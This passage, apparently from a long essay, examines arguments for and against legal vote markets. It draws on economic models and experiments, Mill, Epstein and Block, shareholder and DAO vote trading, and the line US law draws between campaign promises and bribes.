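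Organised sellers would change more. If the voters could bind themselves to sell together or not at all, the buyer would have to offer each of them $1,000, about $100 million in total. He would pay that only if the measure was worth more to him than it cost them. Dal Bó shows that voters who can sign enforceable contracts can drive the price up by agreeing to fine anyone who votes yes, and he suggests that disciplined political parties do something similar for legislators. He also describes a defence that needs no contracts, a rule that lets any member of a committee insist on unanimity. This would protect three neighbours with a green, but in a general election it would let one voter block any measure.

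Some laboratory evidence suggests that organisation helps. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a review of the research, describes a 2014 experiment in which a minority of two faced a majority of three. When the five traded votes individually, the minority won too often, and the group did worse than it would have under ordinary majority voting. When one leader from each side negotiated for the rest, the group did better than under majority voting, although the minority won less often than it ideally should have.

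Two recent computer science papers, *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) and *Coalition Tactics* (2026), take the cost of changing each voter's ballot as given and examine whether a briber can get the result he wants. In the 2025 paper, the cost may be the same for everyone, differ from voter to voter, or depend on which parties change places in a voter's ranking. This analysis would help someone who already knew the prices, but it doesn't show how low prices would go in a legal market, which is what matters to people outside the deal.

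### When voters buy from each other

Voters can also trade among themselves, as Andy and Ben did, but such a market may have no stable price. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, give an example with three voters. Maud and Mary want the same option and would pay 10 and 12 to get it, while Eve would pay 30 to get the other. Eve is outvoted, though she cares more than the other two put together. She could win by buying Maud's vote for 11. But then Mary's vote is worthless and she will sell it at any price, so the price can't stay at 11. If the price falls to zero, Eve still wants another vote, but nobody has a reason to supply it. No price makes the number of votes for sale equal the number that people want.

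Casella and colleagues model a vote market in which voters can choose at random between buying and selling, so that supply and demand match on average. They assume that each voter starts with one vote and enough money, is equally likely to be on either side, and doesn't know which side the others are on. All the voters then offer to sell except the two who care most. The one who cares most tries to buy enough votes for an outright majority, and the other chooses at random between doing the same and selling. Whenever any trade takes place, one person ends up with a majority of the votes and decides the outcome.

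One voter can buy control of a decision cheaply. If the voter who cares most values the decision even slightly more than the voter who cares second most, the price of a vote is what the decision is worth to the second voter, divided by one more than the number of voters. In a committee of 501 where the decision is worth $1,000 to that second voter, a vote costs about $2, so the 250 extra votes needed for a majority cost about $500.

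The dictator is one of the two people who care most, which is a point in the market's favour, but no one else's opinion affects the result. In a group of 101, an ordinary majority vote gives each person the result they want about 54% of the time, because their own vote slightly improves their chances. In a vote market, the dictator always gets the result they want and each of the other 100 people gets it half the time, so the average is 50.5%.

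The market therefore does better than majority voting only if the dictator cares enough to make up for what the others lose. The larger the group, the more the dictator must care relative to the average voter. With 501 voters, Casella and colleagues calculate that the keenest voter must care at least about 20 times as much as the average. The same formula gives about 250 times for Nora's town of 100,001. If the strength of people's feelings is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, majority voting does better in a group of any size.

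An experiment at the California Institute of Technology in June 2009 tested the theory with 56 students in committees of five or nine. The computer assigned each student a side at random and a number of points for winning, and the students had two minutes to buy and sell votes before the ballot. The students did this 20 times and earned an average of $29 each. In some rounds one or two students had far more at stake than the rest, and in others most of the stakes were high.

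Prices began well above the prediction and fell as the students gained experience. In the committees of five, one of the two students with the most at stake ended up with a majority of the votes in 62.5% of rounds. In the committees of nine, where a buyer needed four extra votes instead of two, this happened in only 10% of rounds. The economists suspect that two minutes was too short for the larger market to settle. Dictatorship, where one student holds a majority of the votes, became more common with practice in both committee sizes.

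Casella and colleagues calculated what the same students would have earned on average under majority voting. The market did significantly worse in all four settings where most of the stakes were high. Of the four settings where a few students had much more at stake than the others, it did significantly better in one and made no clear difference in three. These were small committees of students playing for modest sums, so the results are weak evidence of how a real electorate would behave. But they do support the theory that markets move votes towards those who care more and often move too many, which is the point that matters most for Freiman's argument from strength of feeling.

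In Casella and Turban's model, where everyone knows who is on which side, the minority can have a very large advantage. Casella and Macé report that as the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, whether it makes up 40% of the voters or 4%.

### Markets that do better than majority voting

The economists who reached more favourable conclusions changed the rules of the market. Casella and Macé describe a 1996 model by Philipson and Snyder in which a floor manager, like the official who organises a party's votes in a legislature, sets prices and arranges all the trades. The manager knows which side everyone is on, and trades go through only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. The sellers then share the money equally.

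This rule works well in Mankiw's example. Passing the project would cost Ben and Carl $3 each, so Andy would have to pay them at least $6 in total. He gains only $5 after tax, so there is no sale and the wasteful project fails. If Andy valued the project at $10, he would gain $7 after tax and could pay Ben and Carl $3.25 each, which would leave all three better off.

The rule works because it leaves nobody outside the deal, but it also lets one reluctant seller stop a good trade. In Casella and Macé's example, two minority voters value winning at 4 each, and three majority voters value it at 1, 1 and 5. The minority ought to win by 8 to 7, but it would have to pay all three sellers the 5 that the most reluctant one wants. That comes to 15, more than the 8 that winning is worth to the minority. In an electorate of thousands, somebody would nearly always hold out.

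Another approach is to give each side power in proportion to its share of the votes, so that no single vote swings the whole result. Casella and Macé report work by Xefteris and Ziros on such systems. If voters don't know one another's preferences and either side is equally likely to gain from a trade, outsiders have no reason to expect harm from it, and every voter is on average at least as well off as without trade. In a laboratory test, the groups did gain, though some participants lost in the long run. If voters do know one another's preferences, trade can leave the group worse off even under power-sharing.

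Voters could also buy votes from the election authority, at a price that rises with the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. Each extra vote costs more than the one before, so someone who cares twice as much as Nora will buy about twice as many, and can't cheaply buy a majority. The authority divides the money among the voters. When Goeree and Zhang tried this in a laboratory, it produced significantly better results than majority voting, and 90% of the experienced groups chose to keep it. But the theory behind it assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is untrue of rich and poor voters.

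It is still an open question whether trading votes for votes helps the group as a whole, as *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) acknowledges. Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes for money improves on majority voting only under strong and restrictive assumptions. They are more hopeful about vote credits. Two vote-credit systems performed well in a survey of about 600 Californians, who voted on four propositions proposed for the 2016 ballot. This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the survey produced only one set of votes under each system, which the researchers resampled thousands of times by computer. Vote credits also allow a version of the trade they were meant to replace. If each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last, two people who agree on two questions but care most about different ones can each split their credits across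 both, and together get the same number of votes for half the credits.

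## Votes as a share in the power of the state

In Mankiw's example, Carl has to pay the $3 tax because the town will make him. Carl could have ignored the deal if Andy had bought Ben's bicycle, but Andy bought Ben's vote, and the resulting tax binds all three of them. The main reason to treat votes differently from other goods is that a vote is a small share in power over people who cannot refuse the result.

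### Mill on the vote as a trust

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), gave the classic version of the argument.

1. Nobody can have a moral right to power over other people, though the law may grant a legal one.
2. So anyone who has such power holds it as a trust, and must use it for the public good.
3. Voters have power over other people.
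4. So voters hold their votes as a trust.

If the vote were a voter's private right and not a trust, Mill asked, "on what ground can we blame him for selling it"? Nobody expects a man to think only of the public when he decides what to do with his house or his government bonds. Mill thought a voter was more like a juror, whose verdict should have nothing to do with his personal wishes. By contrast, a club member voting on whether to admit a newcomer may please himself, because he is deciding only whom he is willing to associate with.

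Mill also thought citizens should vote as if they were the only voter and the whole election depended on them. Nora couldn't then justify accepting $5 for her vote on the grounds that it was unlikely to decide the result. If she were the only voter, she would be choosing whether to take $5 and cost the town $100 million.

Mill took the growth of bribery in the England of his time as evidence that landlords and employers were losing control over voters, since a landlord whose tenants vote as he orders has no need to pay them. He thought the greater danger by then was the voters' own selfishness.

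Even if the vote is a trust, a voter may still be allowed to take money for it. Trustees often receive a fee, for example for looking after a children's fund, but they may not take money from a stranger who wants to use the fund for himself. In one of the cases that Brennan's defenders use, someone pays a well-informed citizen to vote as her conscience tells her, which is something like paying a trustee's fee. Mill's argument gives no reason to object to that sale, but it does imply that Nora acts wrongly if she votes for Tom's candidate only because of the $50.

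Mill's argument equally condemns an unpaid voter who wants lower taxes for himself and doesn't care who suffers. Mill accepted this, and thought such voters had the feelings of a despot "on a humbler scale". But states do not punish selfish voting, so anyone who wants to punish vote selling has to explain what makes it worse. Jeffers describes a similar modern view, in which votes resemble parental rights and jury service. Parents may not sell their rights concerning their children, because those rights exist for raising children and not for profit. That is a fair description of how we treat votes, but it doesn't show what would go wrong if we treated them differently.

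### What buyers would do with the votes

Tobin, who wrote *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), was not opposed to markets in general. According to a retrospective with the same main title (Dimand, 2003), he wanted to give poor people cash and let markets set prices, while distributing a few essentials equally outside the market.

Selling a vote gives the buyer some control over what the police and the tax office do to the seller's neighbours. Selling a bread ration leaves only the seller hungry, even if the state hands out rations as equally as votes. Tobin feared that control over state coercion would pass to the rich, especially people who owed their wealth to government privilege. For example, the owner of a company with the town's only bus licence would have more to lose than anyone else if a mayor hostile to the company won, and could buy votes with the profits from the licence.

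Tobin's worry was partly about inequality between rich and poor. But even if everyone in town had the same amount of money, the bus owner would still have a reason to buy votes that the other residents didn't share.

The law professor Richard Epstein developed this point in *Why Restrain Alienation?* (Columbia Law Review, 1985). Alienation is the legal term for transferring a right to someone else. Epstein usually wants the state to let people sell what is theirs, including their organs, so he needed a special reason for stopping them from selling their votes. His argument has four steps.

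1. People buy votes because they want control of the public machinery, such as taxes, contracts and licences.
2. A buyer who gains control can recover the price of the votes from the treasury.
3. Direct controls on this kind of abuse, such as constitutional limits and lawsuits, are imperfect.
4. So a ban on selling votes is a worthwhile extra safeguard, because it is cheap.

The third step is easy to believe. A court can cancel a contract that the mayor awards to his brother, but a vote buyer might ask for a road past his land or an inspector who is slow to visit his factory. Officials also grant favours like these for good reasons, so it is easier to prove that someone paid for votes than to prove why an official granted a particular favour.

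In his second step, Epstein treats the treasury as a common pool, a resource from which each member can take the gain while all share the loss. He compares it with a river. Under the traditional English rule, which many American states adopted, people who own land along a river may use its water on that land but may not sell it to someone far away. Suppose a farmer takes ten units of water and six drain back into the river. If he instead sells the ten units to a city over the hill, nothing drains back, and the farms downstream lose six units although he has taken no more than before. A court could in principle measure what each farm takes and returns, but it is much easier to detect a pipe carrying water out of the valley.

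But such a ban stops good sales along with bad ones, since the city may need the water far more than the farms do. Many western American states therefore let people sell water rights, after checking that the sale will not harm other users. They can do this because engineers can measure a river reasonably well, whereas nobody can measure the harm a mayor's favours do to a town as precisely.

### The majority's arithmetic

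Epstein also compares votes with company shares. A shareholder's vote normally comes with a stake in the company, so those who vote for a foolish plan lose money by it. This protection is imperfect because a majority can gain from a plan that harms the company as a whole.

Let V be the value of a company under honest management, and V* its lower value after the majority has run it for their own benefit. The majority owns 60% of the shares, and x is the extra fraction of the company's value that they divert to themselves. They gain from the plan if

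(0.60 + x)V* > 0.60V.

Suppose V is 100, V* is 80 and x is 0.20. The left side is then 0.80 × 80 = 64, and the right side is 60.

| | Honest management | The majority's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 60% of the shares | 60 | 64 |
| Minority, with 40% of the shares | 40 | 16 |
| Whole company | 100 | 80 |

The majority gain 4 and the minority lose 24, so 20 is wasted, perhaps because the company now buys its supplies from a badly run firm that the majority own.

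The majority's own shares limit how much they will waste. In this example they gain only if x is more than 0.15. Since the most they can divert is the minority's 40%, they never gain from a plan that leaves the company worth less than 60. A person with a 5% stake who controlled the vote could gain from a plan that left it worth 6. Someone with votes and no shares could gain from any plan that paid them something, even one that ruined a company worth 100 to pay them 1. This is why it matters whether people can sell the vote without the share.

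A lone vote buyer in a large town is close to that last case. Each of the 100,001 residents bears about a hundred-thousandth of the town's losses. In the earlier example, a buyer paid about $250,000 for a majority. If he used it to pass a measure that cost the town $100 million and paid him $1 million, his share of the loss would be about $1,000. He would come out about $749,000 ahead.

Epstein's second step does not describe every buyer, though. Someone who pays indifferent people to vote for women's rights does not plan to recover the money from the treasury. But a vote market can do harm even without looting. In a model by Casella and colleagues, buyers wanted only to get their way on a single decision, and the market still did worse than majority voting unless one voter cared far more than the others.

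### Shareholders who sell their votes

Company votes are a useful test because people do trade them. American courts used to treat the sale of a shareholder's vote without the share as void, and New York still bans it by statute. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, relaxed its rule in *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982). The airline Texas International wanted to reorganise, but a large shareholder that could block the plan objected that it would be costly for them. The airline lent this shareholder money on easy terms, and the shareholder dropped its objection. The court called this vote buying but held that vote buying is not always illegal. A deal is void if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders, and otherwise the court examines whether it was fair to them. The court upheld this deal because the other shareholders knew about the loan and approved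 it.

In 2010 Delaware's Supreme Court considered a fight for control of EMAK, a marketing company. A former employee owned 150,000 shares that he was not yet allowed to transfer. He sold a buyer the votes and the right to whatever the shares would eventually bring. The court found no improper vote buying, because the buyer now stood to gain or lose with the company. It threw out the votes anyway, since the employee's contract barred the transfer. The court's reasoning on vote buying, like Epstein's inequality, depended on how much the person who controls the votes would lose from a bad decision.

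Investors can also get votes by borrowing shares. The borrower pays a fee, leaves a deposit, and returns the shares later. Whoever holds a company's shares on a fixed day, called the record date, can vote at its next meeting, so an investor who borrows shares for that one day gets the votes with almost none of the risk of owning the shares. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy, Musto and colleagues, 2007) found that lending of American shares rose around record dates but that borrowers on average paid nothing extra, which means the average price of a vote was zero.

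Cowen's argument about cheap votes would lead us to expect this, but Christoffersen and colleagues have a more favourable explanation. Lenders who know little about a question may be happy to let a better-informed investor decide it, since both want the share price to rise. Votes changed hands more often in companies that had performed badly, especially when the result was close. Trading was also associated with support for shareholders' proposals and opposition to the management's. If this explanation is right, selling votes did these companies some good. But the explanation depends on shareholders wanting much the same thing, and the residents of a town do not, since Nora may want a library while the bus owner wants to keep his licence.

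Large shareholders are also careful about when they give up their votes. *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* (Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess, 2015) found that big investors limited their share lending or called shares back before the record date, and that they called back more when a company had performed poorly or the vote seemed likely to matter. A pension fund with 3% of a company has a real chance of changing the result, so it has a much stronger reason to keep its votes than one voter among 100,001.

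Shareholders can hold votes in a company without a financial stake in it. In 2004 the hedge fund Perry owned about seven million shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug company, Mylan, had agreed to buy at a high price. Mylan's shareholders could have stopped the purchase, so Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan's shares and made contracts with banks that passed any gain or loss on those shares to the banks. Perry could then vote the shares without being affected by their price, and it would profit from its King shares if Mylan overpaid. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black call this empty voting. The takeover later collapsed for other reasons, so Perry's votes never decided it.

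### Votes in blockchain organisations

Company directors have legal duties, and judges can undo their actions. Some organisations that run on blockchains (shared digital ledgers) began with much weaker controls. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, members vote on proposals with digital tokens they own. A computer program then carries out the result, and it can pay out the common fund without the approval of a treasurer or court.

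Suppose a DAO has issued 10,000 tokens at $1 each and holds the $10,000 in its treasury. It still sells new tokens to anyone at the same price. A newcomer buys 10,001 tokens, which raises the treasury to $20,001, and proposes that the DAO send him all of it. He has 10,001 of the 20,001 votes, so the proposal passes. He gets his own money back, along with the $10,000 that belonged to the other token holders.

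This is the purest form of Epstein's second step, since the newcomer recovers the whole price of his majority from the treasury. He owns about half the tokens, but this stake doesn't restrain him because he is taking everything.

Something similar happened to Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth a dollar. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion and used it to get more than the two-thirds of votes needed for an emergency decision. The attacker then approved a proposal to hand over the project's funds and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million. As in Epstein's example, the winner gained nothing from a large part of the loss.

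People also rent out DAO votes openly. In 2025 someone paid a service called LobbyFi about $10,000 to use votes attached to tokens worth about $6.5 million in Arbitrum, a large DAO, and cast them in an election to a paid oversight committee. On the exchange Curve, token holders vote on which trading pools will receive newly created tokens, and projects pay them to choose particular pools. The projects hope to receive new tokens worth more than they spent on votes. All token holders bear the cost, because the new tokens dilute the value of the old ones.

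DAO designers can make it harder for someone to buy a majority suddenly. They can stop selling new tokens after the first distribution, make newcomers wait before they vote, or give more weight to tokens that someone has held for a long time. Such rules resemble the residence requirements in many public elections. They do not stop established members from renting out their votes. A limit on how many tokens one person may hold is also hard to enforce, since one rich buyer can pose as many small ones.

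These cases are a harsh test of vote selling because DAOs lack many of the safeguards that governments have. Public officials face courts, newspapers and auditors, and no mayor can empty a town's bank account in a few seconds. Still, Epstein predicted that people would buy votes to raid a common pool if nobody stopped them, and the DAOs provide evidence that they do.

### Leaving, agreeing and limited purposes

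Defenders of the ban on selling votes often accept that shareholders may sell theirs. Their usual reason for treating citizens differently is that shareholders chose to join the company, can leave it, and have risked only a limited sum.

In *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) describes three people, Seller, Upright and Buyer, who are camping in the wilderness until the end of the summer and cannot leave the group. They have materials for either fishing rods or bows and arrows, and they agree to vote on which to make. Someone on the winning side will enforce the decision with the camp's only gun. Seller and Upright prefer rods, but Buyer pays Seller a small sum to vote for bows, which win two votes to one.

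Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that Upright has no obligation to accept this result and that the others have no right to enforce it. His main reason is that the campers' views about what to do should have equal authority, but being unable to leave also matters. If Upright could catch a bus home that evening, the sale might still be unfair, but Upright would not have to spend a summer hunting at gunpoint. Lippert-Rasmussen takes up the philosopher Niko Kolodny's point that political decisions typically rest on force, and most citizens are in Upright's position, since they can move to another town or country only by giving up a job, a house or a language.

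The right to leave protects people less than it seems to. If a company's shareholders pass a ruinous plan, the share price falls at once, so even a shareholder who sells the next day takes the loss. Likewise, a homeowner who leaves a badly run town will get less for the house.

Some DAOs have a better rule, known as rage quitting. Members who oppose a decision can leave with their share of the treasury before it takes effect. In Epstein's example, the minority would leave with their 40 before the plan began, and the majority would have nobody to take from. In 2023 the owners of more than half the tokens in Nouns, another DAO, left under a similar rule with about $27 million. Some of them had bought their tokens cheaply to cash them in, so even this rule gave outsiders a way to profit from the common fund. No state could offer a similar rule, because Carl cannot take his share of the roads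 and the police with him and go on living in the same house.

Whether people consented to vote sales makes a clearer difference. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions a rival explanation of the camping story, that the sale was wrong only because the campers had all assumed nobody would buy votes. If they had agreed beforehand to allow vote buying, Upright would have much less to complain about. A company can put a rule about vote sales in its charter, and investors who dislike the rule can buy other shares. But most citizens become subject to a state's rules by being born there, without first agreeing to them.

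A company's purposes are also limited. A majority of shareholders can waste the money that others invested, but it can't jail them or take their children into care. A town's voters sometimes choose officials who can do these things. Someone could therefore consistently accept vote sales in companies and reject them in public elections. Delaware's judges examine company vote sales for fairness even though shareholders can leave, so the case for suspicion is stronger where people cannot leave.

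### Block's reply to Epstein

In *Epstein on alienation*, the economist Walter Block (2006) attacked Epstein from a more libertarian position, rejecting all of his restrictions, including those on guns, alcohol, drugs, some books and votes. Block argued that Epstein's reasons would justify bans that Epstein himself would refuse. For example, Epstein would stop people from publishing instructions for building an atomic bomb because the information could be extremely harmful. Block replied that Marxist books are far more harmful, yet Epstein would not ban them.

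The same method works against a simple version of the argument about votes. Unpaid voters have elected politicians who then plundered the treasury. If the risk of plunder is enough to justify a ban on selling votes, the state should also ban unpaid votes for politicians who are likely to plunder, which is absurd.

Epstein has a good answer, because he never relied on harm alone. If the state banned harmful unpaid votes, officials would have to decide which candidates are dangerous, and a government could use that power to ban the opposition. Officials enforcing a ban on payment only have to establish that somebody paid. The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, that the ban is easy to enforce and hard to abuse. It would be much weaker if the police rarely caught anyone, or if officials used the law mainly to harass their opponents.

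Jeffers names Block as a notable exception among writers sympathetic to vote markets, most of whom want conditions or regulations. Block's general view of elections helps explain this. Block's *Voting* (2018) holds that a democratic vote is legitimate only if everyone concerned has agreed to be bound by it. For example, a chess club may vote on whether to meet on Tuesdays or Wednesdays if all its members have agreed to follow the result. On this view, national elections fail the test whether or not anyone sells a vote.

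Block nevertheless defends voting as a kind of self-defence. He imagines slaves whose master lets them choose between two overseers: Baddy, who beats them all the time, and Goody, who beats them less often and more gently. Block thinks the slaves may vote for Goody without endorsing slavery. The libertarian writer Wendy McElroy objects that nobody has a right to impose even a lesser evil on others, and that an elected politician has power over everyone in the area, including people who voted against him. Block replies that practically all the slaves would prefer Goody, so a vote for him does not harm them.

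The example is less helpful to a defender of vote sales. Suppose Baddy offers a cigarette to each of a hundred slaves who votes for him. Each slave reasons that one vote will almost certainly not decide the matter, and takes the cigarette. Baddy wins, and all the slaves are beaten more. Neeman's work on cheap votes suggests that this could easily happen. If voting is justified because it lets people defend themselves against bad rulers, then letting those rulers buy votes for almost nothing is a serious problem. Block could still deny that an illegitimate state has any right to ban vote sales.

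### Would a smaller state remove the motive?

A libertarian could also propose limiting what governments can hand out. If they had little to give, nobody would pay much to control them, and a ban on selling votes would be unnecessary. Epstein might have found this attractive, since in the same year as his article he published *Takings*, which argues that American courts should use the constitution to strike down a great deal of redistribution. He still wanted the ban as a second safeguard.

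One difficulty with relying on a smaller prize is that the price of votes falls with it. Suppose a constitutional limit halves what the town in Nora's example may take, from $1,000 a resident to $500. Nora's expected loss also halves, so the buyer can offer her $2.50 instead of $5. He now pays $125,000 to take $50 million, instead of $250,000 to take $100 million. In both cases the measure takes $400 from the residents for every dollar he spends on votes. The motive to buy votes therefore remains until the prize is too small to be worth the trouble of finding 50,001 sellers.

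A government that small could do very little. It could not choose where to build a road, since every route makes somebody's land more valuable. Somebody also has to enforce the limits, and a buyer who can purchase the majority that appoints the judges or amends the constitution can weaken or remove them. The limits are still worth having because they raise the number of offices and votes that a buyer must control, but they work better alongside a ban on vote markets than in place of one.

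### Unpaid votes also command other people

The best reply to this line of argument is that ordinary votes are also a share in the power of the state. Freiman's presumption of voter liberty starts from this point, as does a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. A majority whose votes nobody bought can also satisfy Epstein's inequality. If a town's voters share wealth of 100 equally, 60% of them can legally pass a budget that wastes 20 and shifts 20% of the remaining 80 to themselves. Their total rises from 60 to 64, while everyone else's falls from 40 to 16.

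So selling votes cannot be wrong just because it gives someone power over others. But a sale can change how much the people in control have at stake. An unpaid majority that votes for its own interests bears at least half the town's losses, while a buyer can get the same power and bear almost none of them. A politician who wins honestly may also have a tiny stake and want to steal. But voters can refuse to elect a known thief, and they have no reason to elect him unless he gives them something, such as payment for their votes.

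Suppose a regulated market let each citizen buy only one extra vote. To win in a town of 100,001, at least 25,001 buyers would have to vote together, since each would cast two votes. They would bear about a quarter of the town's losses, so they would never gain from a plan that left the town with less than a quarter of its value. This is worse than rule by an ordinary majority, which bears at least half the losses, but far better than rule by a single buyer, who bears almost none. A rich buyer could get round the limit by paying other people to buy votes for him, so the state would have to police those payments.

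The limit would also do nothing about a candidate who offers to pay voters from the treasury after winning, because that candidate spends none of their own money on votes and so has no expense to recover.

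## Campaign promises, cash pledges and prize draws

Most democracies allow candidates to offer voters payments from the treasury. Parties promise farm subsidies, tax cuts and larger pensions at every election. The Boston Globe columnist Jeff Jacoby recalls a remark by the law professor Pamela Karlan that American politicians may buy votes only wholesale. Freiman bases his remaining argument for vote markets on the same observation, using the example of a candidate who promises a subsidy to win over corn farmers.

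1. If offering voters material benefits that appeal to their self-interest should be a crime, then promising the subsidy should be a crime.
2. Promising the subsidy should not be a crime.
3. So offering voters such benefits should not be a crime either.

The argument removes only one reason for banning vote sales, because a payment may be wrong in some other way that a subsidy is not.

### Cash now or a subsidy later

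Suppose the subsidy is worth $1,000 to each farmer, and a rival candidate offers the same farmers $1,000 each in cash.

| | $1,000 in cash for a vote | A promised subsidy of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The candidate or a backer | Taxpayers |
| How certain it is | The voter can have the money before election day | The candidate has to win, keep the promise and get it passed |
| Whether it is public | No, because it is illegal | Yes |
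| Who receives it | People who agree to sell | All corn farmers, including those who voted against it |
| Who approves it | The buyer and the seller | The legislature |

Sandel thought that none of the differences he considered made a promised subsidy better in principle than cash for votes. Public funding makes the subsidy worse, because taxpayers who had no part in the deal have to pay for it. Cash for votes costs them nothing unless the buyer later recovers the money from the treasury, as Epstein expects.

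Sandel answered the point about certainty by saying that voters can discount a doubtful promise. If a farmer thinks there is a 30% chance of getting the $1,000 subsidy, the promise is worth $300. Cash can be uncertain too. Thom Brooks's *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises* describes buyers who cut banknotes in half, or hand out one shoe of a pair, and deliver the rest only if their candidate wins. Brooks also thinks secrecy is not an inherent difference between vote buying and campaign promises, since buyers would have no reason to hide if the law allowed the purchase.

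Sandel was too quick to dismiss the question of who receives the money. He is right that promises often target narrow groups, but if the candidate wins, a farmer gets the promised subsidy however he voted. If the subsidy is worth $300 to him and his vote has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the election, voting for the candidate is worth about a third of a cent. A buyer who can check his ballot pays him $1,000 for the same vote.

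This removes the trap in Umbers's example, in which a rich backer pays $20 a vote to pass a proposal that costs every citizen $100. Suppose the backer instead promises $20 to every citizen if the proposal passes, however they vote. If Nora's vote doesn't decide the result, she ends up with the same money either way. If it does, voting yes leaves her $80 worse off, so she votes no, and so does everyone else. To win them over, the backer would have to promise at least $100 each.

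A promise can therefore win over self-interested voters only if keeping it would make them better off, while a payment can win votes for something that harms every seller. Promises can still do a lot of damage, because most residents of Nora's town would never notice paying about $1 each to give a hundred farmers $1,000 apiece. But if they did notice, they could vote against the subsidy without giving up any money.

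Brooks denies that the incentives differ. He says a voter can take the cash and secretly vote for someone else, so neither reward depends on how the person votes. That is true of an illegal purchase that the buyer can't check, but not of the market Freiman defends, in which buyers would either see the ballot or cast it themselves.

According to Jacoby, Karlan gives two further reasons for treating payments differently from promises. Voters get a promised benefit only if the public elects the candidate, whereas a cash deal doesn't depend on the public's decision. And a candidate who has already paid a voter may feel that she owes him nothing more. The second reason is a good one, because farmers who don't get their subsidy can complain and vote the candidate out, but someone who has received his $1,000 has no grounds for complaint.

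### Is a promise a contract?

According to Brooks, Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Vote Buying and Election Promises* (2011) that vote buying is a contract, which binds both sides, while an election promise binds only the candidate. On this view, Nora owes Tom her vote if she takes his $50, but if a candidate promises her a library, she can vote for his opponent and still use the library.

Brooks replies that everyday promises and contracts are hard to tell apart. If I agree to pick you up tomorrow afternoon, you will expect me to come whether or not we call it a contract. This shows that a promise can bind the person who makes it as firmly as a contract does. But Lippert-Rasmussen's point was about the person who receives the promise, and nobody thinks Nora owes her vote to every candidate who promises her something.

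Lippert-Rasmussen nevertheless found it hard to see a substantive difference between vote buying and election promises. He examined several ideas of political equality that vote buying might violate, such as equal influence on the result and equal satisfaction of people's interests. He concluded in part that anyone who rejects vote buying because it makes people unequal may also have to reject election promises that do the same. A promise to abolish inheritance tax, for example, might help the rich more than buying a few hundred votes would.

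### Brooks on wrongs that the law can't catch

Brooks holds that paying cash for votes and promising tax cuts can be wrong for the same reason. A candidate who offers money in either form to win votes is trying to manipulate voters into putting private gain ahead of justice. But neither practice is always wrong. A candidate may promise lower taxes because she believes they will create jobs, and buying votes might be justified if it were the only way to keep fascists out of office.

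Brooks accepts much of Sandel's criticism of self-interested promises, but he would not ban them. He imagines two voters who both support a candidate promising a tax cut. One has always believed in low taxes, and the other just wants the money. Brooks thinks only the second has been manipulated, but they cast identical ballots and no official can tell them apart. Voters also need to hear what candidates intend to do, so a ban on all promises would make it impossible to choose sensibly. Brooks concludes that the law should ban vote buying but not promises, because only a ban on vote buying can be enforced.

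Brooks's argument needs a correction, because he says both that officials can easily identify payments and that buyers pay in secret. Promises are much easier to find, since candidates make them on television, but it is hard to decide which of them are corrupt. As in the reply to Block, a court can safely establish that somebody paid for a vote, but not that one party's tax cut was a bribe and the other's pension increase was a policy.

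This is a better reply to Freiman than to Sandel. Freiman reasons that because promises to narrow groups should not be crimes, payments should not be either. But if we tolerate bad promises only because nobody can be trusted to pick them out, it doesn't follow that we should tolerate payments, which can be identified without such judgement. Freiman has a partial answer, since policies that help students, homeowners or the elderly do not seem objectionable to him merely because they help a particular group.

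### Trading votes in a legislature

Freiman makes the same argument about logrolling: if the law tolerates this kind of barter, it should tolerate cash.

Logrolling can harm outsiders. Suppose three districts share all costs equally. A bridge and a farm scheme would cost $9 million each. The bridge would be worth $8 million to the first district, and the farm scheme would be worth $8 million to the second. Neither project is worth anything to the other districts, so each would lose by two votes to one. If the first two legislators trade votes, both projects pass. Their districts each receive $8 million and pay $6 million, so each gains $2 million. The third district pays $6 million and receives nothing, and the three together lose $2 million. If each project had been worth $10 million, the trade would have left the three districts $2 million better off in total, though the third would still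 have lost $6 million.

This is Mankiw's example with votes in place of money, so anyone who opposes vote sales because of externalities should worry about logrolling too. But legislators start with one vote each on every question and must give up their say on one to gain influence on another. In this respect logrolling works more like vote credits than a cash market. A legislator's wealth doesn't help, and the third legislator can try to make a better offer. Legislators also usually vote in public, so their constituents can punish them for a bad trade.

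### A promise to take a pay cut

In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the United States Supreme Court considered when a campaign promise becomes a bribe. Carl Brown ran for county commissioner in Jefferson County, Kentucky, in 1979 against the incumbent, Earl Hartlage. At a press conference, Brown and a fellow candidate promised to cut each commissioner's salary by $3,000 a year, which they said would save taxpayers $36,000 over a term. That was about five cents for each of the county's roughly 700,000 residents.

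Kentucky prohibited candidates from promising anything of value in return for votes, and its courts had held that this covered an offer to serve for less than the official salary. Brown withdrew his promise to serve for less when he learned about the law. He won the election, but Hartlage sued and a state appeals court declared it void. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that punishing Brown for his promise violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

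Justice William Brennan's opinion accepted that states may ban the purchase of votes, and said that no real democracy chooses its leaders by "auction or barter". But Brown had said how he would use public power if he won, rather than offering anyone a private payment. Because he made the promise openly, Hartlage could criticise it, and the savings would have gone to all taxpayers, including those who voted for Hartlage. The Court compared his promise to one to lower taxes, or to raise them to pay for a public service.

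Kentucky also argued that rich candidates could afford to work for less, which would put poorer ones at a disadvantage. The Court answered that a state's fear that voters will choose badly does not justify restricting a candidate's speech.

The Court's distinction avoids Brooks's problem with motives because judges look at what the candidate offered and to whom. A promise that appeals to pure greed can still be protected. But this is a rule about American free speech, and it does not show that an honest vote sale is morally worse than a cynical promise.

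### Trump's $5,000

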